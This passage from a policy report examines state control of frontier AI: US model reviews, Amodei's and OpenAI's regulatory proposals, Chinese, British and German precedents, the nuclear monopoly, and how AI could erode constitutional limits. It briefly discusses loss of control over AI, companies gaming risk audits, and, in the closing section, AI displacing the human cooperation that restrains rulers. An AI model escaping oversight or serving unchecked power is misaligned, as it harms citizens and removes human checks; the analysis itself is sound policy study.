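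These rulings would help a developer if officials demanded friendlier answers about the president, but much less if officials asked it to hold back a model that was good at hacking, because that request might have nothing to do with the company's opinions. The requests with the best safety reasons may therefore be the hardest to challenge in court, and a president could use safety as a pretext. Hashim points out that Trump's supporters may be content with this much discretion now but would not be if a Democrat won in 2028.

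### The case for informal review

Defenders of voluntary review can fairly say that it is faster than legislation. Congress had tried for years to pass a comprehensive AI safety law without success, but the White House could respond to Mythos quickly. Officials can also withdraw a bad request the next day, while a bad statute can last for decades. The June order asks for at most 30 days and leaves the decision to the company, whereas a licensing law would forbid a release until the government approved it.

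This is a strong case for informal action in an emergency, when nobody yet knows what a law should require, but a weaker case for a permanent system. A delay is not really reversible for a company that loses its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that when Anthropic postponed training its own next model by six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

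The claim that voluntary review is less intrusive also depends on whether companies can refuse in practice. After the controls on Fable 5, they had reason to doubt that they could. Altman's praise for the process is weak evidence for the claim, since the same officials would probably review his next model.

A shortage of expertise makes either approach harder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has an annual operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to carry out Trump's AI plan, according to Axios. A new law would not by itself supply the missing experts, but Congress could provide funding along with the legal authority.

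### Amodei's statutory power to block models

Amodei wants Congress to give the government a legal power to block models. He had already proposed a version of this in June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those dangers. Amodei also asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026).

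*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. This would cover internal models, which a veto over releases alone does not reach.

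Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next generation, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under the pacing principle, the government could also stop models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", even if nobody had identified an immediate threat, the Hungarian outlet Portfolio reports. Amodei leaves the thresholds to an expert agency and suggests no figures.

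The power to block would be subject to a defined administrative process, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic. In American law, this usually means an agency tells the company what is wrong, lets it respond, and gives reasons a court can check. Such a process would answer much of the constitutional objection. But the term "unacceptable risk" leaves officials wide discretion until someone sets thresholds, and judges often defer to the government on national security, as Anthropic found in the D.C. Circuit.

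A statute would also increase the government's power. Anthropic could have refused the Mythos request, but a company that defied a lawful order would be breaking the law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. That is a little unfair, since Amodei had asked for guarantees against favouritism in June, though it is much harder to design guarantees that would restrain a determined president than to ask for them.

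The blogger thezvi has nearly the opposite worry in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports the plan but doubts that its audits would be effective, because companies could game their risk reports. Both worries could prove right if officials were harsh with companies they disliked and lenient with their friends. Amodei would keep some checks outside the federal government by letting states pass stricter rules and letting people harmed by AI still sue careless developers that had complied with the federal law.

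Sacks, who had helped stop the May order, calls Anthropic's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He says Anthropic's lobbyists are circulating a draft bill in Congress with a threshold at one hundredth of the computing power needed to train today's frontier models. He says the bill would count a model's original training toward that threshold, along with any later training. A start-up that made small changes to a large, freely available model might then have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators.

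Anthropic's June framework covered only developers that passed a computing threshold and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Sacks's start-up would be exempt if the draft keeps those financial tests, but if the draft has dropped them, he has identified a serious flaw in the bill.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

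Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". They do not think developers alone should decide how far AI may surpass people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

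Their plan relies more on shared technical standards than on a new government power. They suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. Suppose a model reads a passage of *n* words and gives the actual next word a probability of *p*₁, then *p*₂, and so on:

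perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A numerical threshold would leave officials less room for favouritism than a phrase like "unacceptable risk". But someone would have to choose the test passages, and that choice would affect the score. The score also does not show whether a model can break into a power station. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, which has also published perplexity results, says the measure is not enough by itself. Altman and Brockman would use it alongside other tests. They want the criteria for crossing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

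Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's decision to pause work on its strongest models in September had a "real competitive cost", and that they did not know whether rivals followed similar standards. Shared standards would solve this problem only if every leading developer followed them. Amodei concludes that the law must require compliance, because a single company that broke a voluntary promise could endanger everyone.

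### Bills in Congress

Congress had created no such duty by early December. Crowell & Moring describe one proposal, the FRONTIER Act, as requiring internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation, but mention no power to block a model. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte would authorise CAISI in law, according to Transformer.

Sacks says that the draft he attributes to Anthropic's lobbyists would go further and expose companies to a shutdown by court order. If he is right, the government would have to convince a judge before it could stop a model. That would protect a developer better than an agency order that took effect immediately, because the developer might win its appeal only after rivals had overtaken it.

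## State control of AI companies under other constitutions

A rule that requires officials to go to court before they can stop a model protects a developer only if judges can rule against the government. American judges have ruled at least partly in Anthropic's favor against the government. A Chinese company could not count on such a ruling. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, even one that takes over a company.

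### How China directs private companies

Since 2004 China's constitution has let the state expropriate private property only in the public interest, according to law and with compensation, a protection much like the Fifth Amendment's. But the Communist Party leads the courts as well as the ministries, so an owner has little hope of defeating an order that the party's leaders want. The leaders rarely need to expropriate a company anyway, because they can direct it while it stays private.

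Party rules call for a party organisation in any company that employs at least three party members, and the Company Law requires the company to support its activities. A private company's party committee has no formal power over business decisions, but senior managers often sit on it, so officials can tell the company what they want without asking for a board vote.

The state also buys small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. DeepSeek reportedly accepted a similar arrangement in June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, Tencent invested 10 billion yuan but got no votes and cannot sell for five years. A state AI fund invested about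 1 billion yuan, for roughly 0.25% of the company at the reported valuation, but it can vote and can sell at any time. Reuters could not verify the terms, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

Liang kept about 84% control, so the fund cannot outvote him. Its stake is probably more useful for getting information and making requests, which Liang has good reason to take seriously. In November, the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom joined DeepSeek's next funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, but DeepSeek had not disclosed the details.

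Chinese statutes add to the state's influence over AI companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies need their data. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help intelligence agencies extends. American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but an American company can contest such a demand before an independent judge.

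Since August 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. The Chinese government can therefore legally block many releases. Amodei wants Congress to create a similar power in the United States, but Chinese officials use theirs largely to police political content.

The newest controls apply to staff. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* cited anonymous sources who said that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that the authorities choose people more by the importance of their work than by seniority. Some researchers have to give their passports to their employers because they might know state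 or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that it is often unclear whether the company or the government made the rule. Chinese researchers can still resign, but they may be unable to take their knowledge to a foreign rival.

Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, tried to move out of the Chinese state's reach by transferring its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta later agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned two of the founders to Beijing, questioned them about investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April, the state planning agency blocked the purchase and told everyone involved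 to withdraw (BNN Bloomberg, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. It takes this as a warning that a company cannot escape Chinese control by moving its head office if its founders or core technology came from China. The Chinese government was also considering a rule that AI companies must get approval before seeking American investment, and had reportedly warned ByteDance and Moonshot AI, according to Fortune (2026).

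These cases also show the limits of Beijing's control. Manus's founders got as far as a deal with Meta, and officials restrict researchers' travel because they cannot rely on them to stay. Formal ownership would not solve either problem. It would give the state the profits and the right to choose executives, but Beijing can already get most of what it needs for national security. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures only in unusual conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan or an indispensable developer resisting guidance. Even then, it expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, control over computing power and direct instructions.

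Ownership also doesn't reliably show which companies work for the armed forces. The Cairo Review sees no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from American developers. An American takeover would remove private owners who can refuse the government and sue it, as Anthropic did. Private owners in China have much less of that independence, so a takeover there would remove less of it.

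### Britain and Northern Rock

Britain's Parliament can nationalise a company with an ordinary Act, which needs only a simple majority in the House of Commons and, usually, the agreement of the Lords. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges can declare that an Act violates human rights, but the Act remains in force unless Parliament changes it.

The British Parliament has even cancelled compensation after the owners won their case. In 1942 British forces in Burma destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations to keep them from the Japanese. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the claim retroactively.

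The nationalisation of Northern Rock in 2008 shows how Parliament can also control the price. Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, and in August 2007 those markets froze. Its assets were worth more than its debts on paper, but it lacked the cash to pay what it owed. After the BBC reported that it needed help, customers withdrew £4.45 billion, nearly a fifth of its retail deposits, in a few days. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion, and the Treasury had guaranteed about £29 billion more.

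The government looked for a private buyer, but both final proposals depended on continued state support. On 17 February 2008 it announced that it would nationalise the bank. Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act on 21 February, and the Treasury owned the shares the next day.

Investors had last valued those shares at 90p each, or about £379 million in total. The Act left an independent valuer to decide the compensation, but required him to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their special support and would provide no more. A later order also required him to assume that Northern Rock could not stay in business and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. In December 2009 he provisionally concluded that the shares were worth nothing on those assumptions.

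Northern Rock's shareholders contested only the compensation rules, not the nationalisation, as the High Court of Justice's *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009) explains. They relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. They argued that a person who saves someone else's perishable goods deserves a reward but cannot keep the goods. The government was charging Northern Rock a penal rate of interest, expected to get its loans back and hoped to sell the bank at a profit. When it rescued two larger banks later in 2008, it left their shareholders with something.

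The government answered, with good reason, that the bank would have collapsed without public money, so the 90p share price partly reflected help that the shareholders had no right to receive. The largest shareholder, a Cayman Islands hedge fund, had bought all its shares after the Bank of England announced its support for the bank.

The shareholders lost in every court. The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed about how much freedom the government should have, but both asked whether its scheme was "manifestly without reasonable foundation" and decided it was not. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the case in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012). The judges said that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the value of the property it takes, and may pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. But they accepted that the shareholders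 should not profit from value that the public loans had created, because letting them do so would encourage other banks to take risks and expect a rescue.

The ruling would help a government far more against a failing AI company than against a successful one. If a developer were surviving on emergency public loans, Parliament could tell the valuer to disregard the loans, and the owners might get nothing. If the developer could survive without public help, a token payment would probably violate the Convention. Subsidies such as public computing power or cheap electricity might reduce the amount owners are paid, but a valuer could not treat a profitable company as bankrupt just because it had received them.

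Parliament used the same basic method in 2026. The government introduced a steel nationalisation bill on 14 May (Caithness Business, *Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament*, 2026) and had taken over British Steel by mid-July. An independent valuer will decide whether the former owner, the Chinese company Jingye, gets any compensation, DW reported. Jingye has also started consultations under an investment treaty between Britain and China, according to Argus Media. A treaty can therefore give a foreign owner a claim that Britain's constitution does not guarantee.

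A nationalisation law can also give ministers powers beyond ownership. In the House of Lords, two peers tried to amend the UK's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* to remove a clause that would let the business secretary change other laws in connection with a takeover. Parliament's Constitution Committee had recommended removing it. A similar clause in an AI law could let a minister weaken privacy or employment rules without a new Act.

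Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could take its British offices and the shares of its British companies. But it could not make Google's American parent company keep supplying computing power, or hand over copies of the weights held abroad.

### Germany's two property articles

In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court can also strike down a nationalisation law. Article 14 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, guarantees property but adds that property "entails obligations". The state may expropriate only for the public good and under a law that sets the type and extent of compensation. The compensation must fairly balance the interests of the public and the owner, so it can be less than the market price. Owners who think the compensation is too low can go to the ordinary courts.

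Article 15 of Germany's Basic Law lets the legislature transfer land, natural resources and means of production to public ownership or another form of collective enterprise, with compensation. Its purpose is to change who owns part of the economy and in whose interest it operates. Taking property for a particular project, such as a farmer's field for a motorway, falls under Article 14. Germany did not use Article 15 in the Basic Law's first 75 years.

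The main modern test of Article 15 is about housing. In 2021 about 59% of Berlin voters supported using it to take over the flats of large private landlords, but the vote did not bind the city government. An expert commission concluded in 2023 that the city could lawfully do this, and most of its members thought the city could pay less than market value.

It is less clear whether Article 15 covers an AI developer. Some German scholars limit "means of production" to what a business needs to make goods, while others include service companies. A data centre looks more like a factory than model weights do, but no court has decided whether either qualifies. If the legislature wanted to take over only one dangerous model, Article 14 would probably fit better.

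A ban on releasing a model would probably not be expropriation in Germany. In 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the law closing the country's nuclear plants did not expropriate their owners, because the state acquired nothing. But the court required a remedy for some lost production rights and for investments the companies had made after the government extended the plants' lives in 2010. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion. A developer that built a data centre in reliance on an official promise might have a similar claim if the state then banned its models.

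### States without a frontier developer

Most countries, including Germany, have no leading AI developer to nationalise. When Britain took over British Steel, the business secretary, Peter Kyle, said the country could not be "wholly dependent" on foreign suppliers who might "hold us hostage", according to Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership*. Many governments have the same fear about AI. Britain could take over British Steel because its blast furnaces are in Scunthorpe, England, but the leading AI companies and most of their assets are in the United States and China.

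A state without an AI developer can still regulate how people use AI within its borders. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month, until the company improved its privacy protections. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Smaller countries have less leverage, because a company may give up their market rather than comply.

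A state could also seize a local data centre. It would get the buildings and chips, but the developer might be able to delete the weights or cut off access remotely. Even if officials obtained a working copy of the model, they would get no further updates, and it might be out of date within months.

In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law that gave it a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

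Dependence on foreign AI can weaken a country's self-government even if its elections and courts work well. Suppose a welfare office uses an American model to assess claims. Parliament sets the rules on who qualifies, but a foreign company can change how the model applies them, and a foreign government can cut off the service. The country's voters cannot remove either one. Legislators might also avoid passing a strict AI law if they feared losing a model that much of the civil service relied on.

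The US government's request to limit access to Mythos and its controls on Fable 5 make a cut-off easier to imagine. Another warning came in 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

Countries already depend on imported oil, aircraft and software without giving up self-government. AI companies want foreign customers, and a government can buy from several suppliers or download a model. The Cairo Review argues that American restrictions make open Chinese models more attractive abroad, because Washington cannot withdraw them. Beijing cannot take back a downloaded copy either, but it could stop the release of newer models. A country using the model would also still need foreign chips and people able to find any political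 bias in it.

According to Kalash, these worries motivate current public spending on AI in Europe, India and the Gulf. Britain also treats data centres as critical national infrastructure.

Supporters of national or European AI argue that it would keep essential services running in a dispute, give governments more bargaining power, and train experts who could inspect foreign models. The main objection is the cost. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", a small fraction of what the largest American cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure that year. If a European developer fell far behind, most businesses would still use American models, and the developer would probably train its own models on American-designed chips.

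The case is stronger if the aim is only to run public services. Tax offices, courts and hospitals could often manage with a model somewhat behind the best, as long as it ran on computers their country controlled. Such a model would not protect the country from a rival with superintelligence, which is one reason smaller states might prefer a joint project.

Even a modest national AI effort needs skilled people. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should keep them through better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed research security, rather than copying China's coercive controls. If a country did build a leading AI developer, its own government could nationalise the company, which in Britain would take only an Act of Parliament.

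## How state control of nuclear weapons changed constitutional government

The United States put a decisive technology, nuclear energy, under state ownership by ordinary legislation. President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act* on 1 August 1946, a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act is the closest precedent for a democracy monopolising superintelligence, and critics have argued for decades that nuclear weapons weakened the Constitution.

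### Materials and secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The government also owned every plant that produced it, apart from research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the plants under contract. Anyone who already held fissile material lost title to it and was owed just compensation. An owner who thought the sum too low could take half and sue for the rest.

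Congress treated information much the same way. "Restricted data" meant all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or generating power from it, unless the government cleared the data for publication. Unlike most secrets, which become secret when an official classifies them, restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist worked it out alone, so lawyers call it "born secret". A person who disclosed it to harm the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended that penalty.

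In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only public sources, but a federal judge blocked the article. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows such a rule.

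### The commission and the joint committee

The War Department wanted a law that kept the military closely involved in atomic energy and made it hard for a president to remove the people in charge. Truman supported that bill at first but privately withdrew his support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. Congress instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many members of Congress disliked giving the commission "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without it.

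To oversee the commission, Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Joint committees usually just study a subject, but this one could also write legislation, and every atomic energy bill went to it. On the few occasions when the House and Senate passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise. From 1951 the commission also had to bring certain decisions to the committee before acting on them, which gave the committee time to block them. (In *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, the Supreme Court held that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional.)

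Some of the committee's power came from knowing things the rest of Congress did not. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

This was much stronger oversight than Congress has over most secret programmes, but only 18 people carried it out on everyone else's behalf. Nearly all of them wanted more nuclear power, as the commission did, so they were better at speeding up the programme than at questioning its safety. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure whether the committee or the commission had decided a given policy. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

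### What went back to private hands

The complete monopoly lasted eight years. In 1954 Congress let companies own and run nuclear reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. In 1964 it let them own the fuel too, but the government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

After 1954 the commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics said it could not do both honestly. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons production to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees.

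### Wills on the presidency

In 2008 Vice President Dick Cheney said that a president who wanted to launch a nuclear attack "doesn't have to check with anybody", but it is hard to find a law that says so. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president have weapons delivered to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". According to the London Review of Books' review of *Bomb Power*, this gave the president unsupervised authority over the bomb. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act formalises nothing about the weapons' use. The second reading fits the text better because the phrase appears in a clause about deliveries.

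The president's sole control of nuclear weapons grew mainly out of practice and began as a restraint on the army. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express approval.

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the president's control of nuclear weapons changed the whole presidency. Earlier wars had suspended parts of the Constitution, but normal government returned when they ended. After 1945 the emergency never ended, because a Soviet attack might leave no time to consult anyone. Presidents needed secrecy to protect the bomb, bases around the world to deliver it and intelligence agencies to watch for rival bombs. They then claimed the same freedom to act alone in ordinary wars. Wills says Congress would gladly have approved the Korean War, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Truman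 not to ask, because asking would weaken the president's authority to act instantly.

Wills considers the Manhattan Project the model for all this and calls it unconstitutional, but he overstates his case when he says that Congress knew nothing about it and authorised none of the money. According to a 1961 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the chairmen of four congressional committees knew about the project and approved its funds, which officials had hidden in other agencies' budgets. Still, the other members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills’ ‘Bomb Power’*, the physicist also lists factual errors, from trivial to significant, in the book's first 26 pages.

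Wills is more convincing on secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the families of men killed in an air force crash sued for negligence. The air force would not show its accident report even to a judge in private, because the plane had carried secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. Wills says that when the report became public decades later, it contained plenty of evidence of negligence and no state secret. By then the government had relied on the ruling in dozens of cases.

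### Scarry on consent to war

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues that no legitimate form of government is compatible with nuclear weapons. In her view, the Constitution allows the country to go to war only if Congress declares the war and the people agree to fight it. She finds the second requirement in the Second Amendment, which she thinks spread control of the country's weapons across the population. A president who wants to invade a country needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers, who can refuse, but he needs only a few officers to destroy it with missiles.

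Congress has not declared war since the invention of atomic weapons, as Scarry points out in *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2014). But it had declared war in only five conflicts before then, and presidents had fought many others without a declaration. *Absolute power*, a hostile review in Business Standard, objects that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago. *Bomb Control*, another hostile review, in Issues in Science and Technology, says Scarry overlooks the Roman Republic, whose constitution allowed for a dictator in emergencies. But a Roman dictator normally had to step down within six months, and an American president's power to launch nuclear weapons has no such time limit.

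### Dahl on rule by experts

The political scientist Robert Dahl worried more about experts than about presidents. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. In an extract from the book in *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) examines "guardianship", Plato's idea that a wise and virtuous minority should rule. He thinks nuclear weapons provide about the strongest case for guardianship, because hardly any subject is as complex and none has such terrible consequences.

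Dahl rejects it because the main decisions are moral, such as whether a country may threaten a massacre to prevent one, which targets it may hit, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Knowing how missiles work does not answer these questions, and Dahl suspects that years of specialising in them may even dull a person's moral sense. Choices that seem technical also involve moral ones. In a West German war game in 1962, the players chose only military targets, but the strikes would have killed 10 to 15 million people.

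Voters have some influence over nuclear policy, but they cannot judge what officials hide from them. Defenders of the present system can point out that an elected president has the final say and that voters can remove a president whose policy they dislike. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also helped bring about the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. At the French test sites in Polynesia, however, secrecy made it easier for the state to expose thousands of civilians to radiation, according to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*.

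### What survived

Courts and voters could still check presidents at home after the bomb, which is evidence against the idea that it turned them into monarchs. Wills counts the steel seizure of 1952 among the powers that Truman claimed because of the new emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled against him. Several presidents who controlled nuclear weapons have lost elections. Civilian control of the weapons also survived. The military has held nearly all of them since the Eisenhower years, but officers may not use them without the president's authority.

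The Cold War probably explains part of the growth in presidential power. In a review of Garry Wills's *Bomb Power*, John Coffey quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark that war naturally strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense. Even without the bomb, the United States would have had a hostile superpower to spy on and allies to defend. When a questioner suggested that the trend went back to the late nineteenth century, Wills answered that the earlier growth was in domestic affairs, and that the intelligence agencies and the security clearance system were new.

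The end of the Cold War was a partial test of these explanations. George Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, thought it should have allowed nuclear decisions to be made more deliberatively, and not by the executive alone. Congress did not take the opportunity. John DiPippa reports in *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* that in November 2017 a congressional committee considered, for the first time in over forty years, limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons. The president still has that power. This counts against the view that the Cold War alone was responsible, although the campaign against terrorism after 2001 gave presidents new reasons for secrecy.

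Some of the loss of democratic control was a choice. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), the political scientist Sterre van Buuren points out that a president has to decide within minutes only when enemy missiles are already in the air. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is enough time to consult at least some members of Congress.

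Democratic control of nuclear weapons is also limited because nobody can reverse a launch and the foreigners it would kill have no vote. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but that a state with nuclear weapons can still decide its other policies democratically. That conclusion seems to fit the American record better than either Scarry's claim that the weapons created a monarchy or the view that they left the Constitution unharmed.

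### How far AI resembles the bomb

The US government had spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb by the end of the war, and it owned the main plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore mostly moved public property from the army to a civilian agency, and few private owners had anything to lose. A government that wanted a similar monopoly over AI would have to take the technology from private owners, who can sue, lobby and demand compensation.

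A government monopoly on AI would also do more harm to civilian users than the nuclear monopoly did. In 1946 nuclear power had no customers, and the Atomic Energy Act stated that the effects of civilian use could not yet be determined. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened only in 1957. Businesses and public services already rely on AI, so a government would immediately face the kind of pressure that opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Keeping control of only the dangerous part, as the government did with nuclear weapons, would probably be harder with AI. Inspectors can tell most reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring its enrichment, but an AI model that is good at repairing software is likely to be good at breaking into it too.

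Fissile material is also much harder to copy than model weights. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with the help of stolen designs, but it first had to build its own reactors and plants. Stolen weights need only advanced chips, which are a better parallel to fissile material because they are scarce and officials can count them. Secrecy by default would be harder to impose as well. In 1946 the government already held most of the important secrets, whereas AI researchers have published many of their methods, and Chinese companies give away strong models. (The act barred the exchange of atomic information with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, but the Soviet Union rejected the American proposal for them, the Baruch Plan.)

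In one respect, AI should be easier to reconcile with a constitution than nuclear weapons are. Decisions to train or release a model usually take weeks or months, so a president could rarely claim there was no time to ask Congress. An intelligence explosion or a fast cyberattack might make that claim more plausible.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is that nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing at home. No president can use them to collect taxes, read people's letters or arrest a newspaper editor. That work still needed people who could refuse, so the practical limits on presidents stayed in place throughout the Cold War. Nuclear weapons were no help to President Nixon in October 1973, when he wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus,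 both left office rather than dismiss Cox. A third official carried out the order, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI could do some of the work of officials and police officers, so the survival of American elections and courts after 1946 is weak evidence that they would survive a state monopoly on superintelligence.

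## How control of superintelligence could weaken limits on power

Nuclear weapons left presidents as dependent as ever on clerks, police officers and taxpayers. Advanced AI might end much of that dependence, and some researchers argue that this would weaken constitutional limits even if nobody repealed them. Their central argument is as follows:

1. Rulers obey legal limits partly because they need the cooperation of many people.
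2. AI could do those people's work.
3. Whoever directed the AI would then need far fewer of them.
4. So legal limits on rulers would lose much of their force.

The third step depends on the AI doing what the ruler wants. An AI that refused unlawful orders would be a new limit on the ruler, and an AI that nobody could control would pose a different problem.

A minister who wants to audit everyone who signed a petition against him needs thousands of clerks, and some of them may refuse. A capable AI could do their work overnight, and the clerks who would have refused might never hear about it. A court could still rule the audits illegal, but only if someone discovered them, and the minister could ignore the ruling more safely if his department kept running without the people who objected.

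A minister could replace clerks with AI that did paperwork as well as they do, even if it was not superintelligent. Superintelligence would also help the minister outmanoeuvre people he could not replace, such as judges, generals and opposition leaders.

### Why rulers need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes three ways in which states depend on their citizens. Taxpayers supply money, mostly without police involvement. Soldiers and police officers supply force, and can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Officials and judges use their own judgment when they write, interpret and enforce the law. Even dictators depend on people, for example to staff the secret police. The paper suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive.

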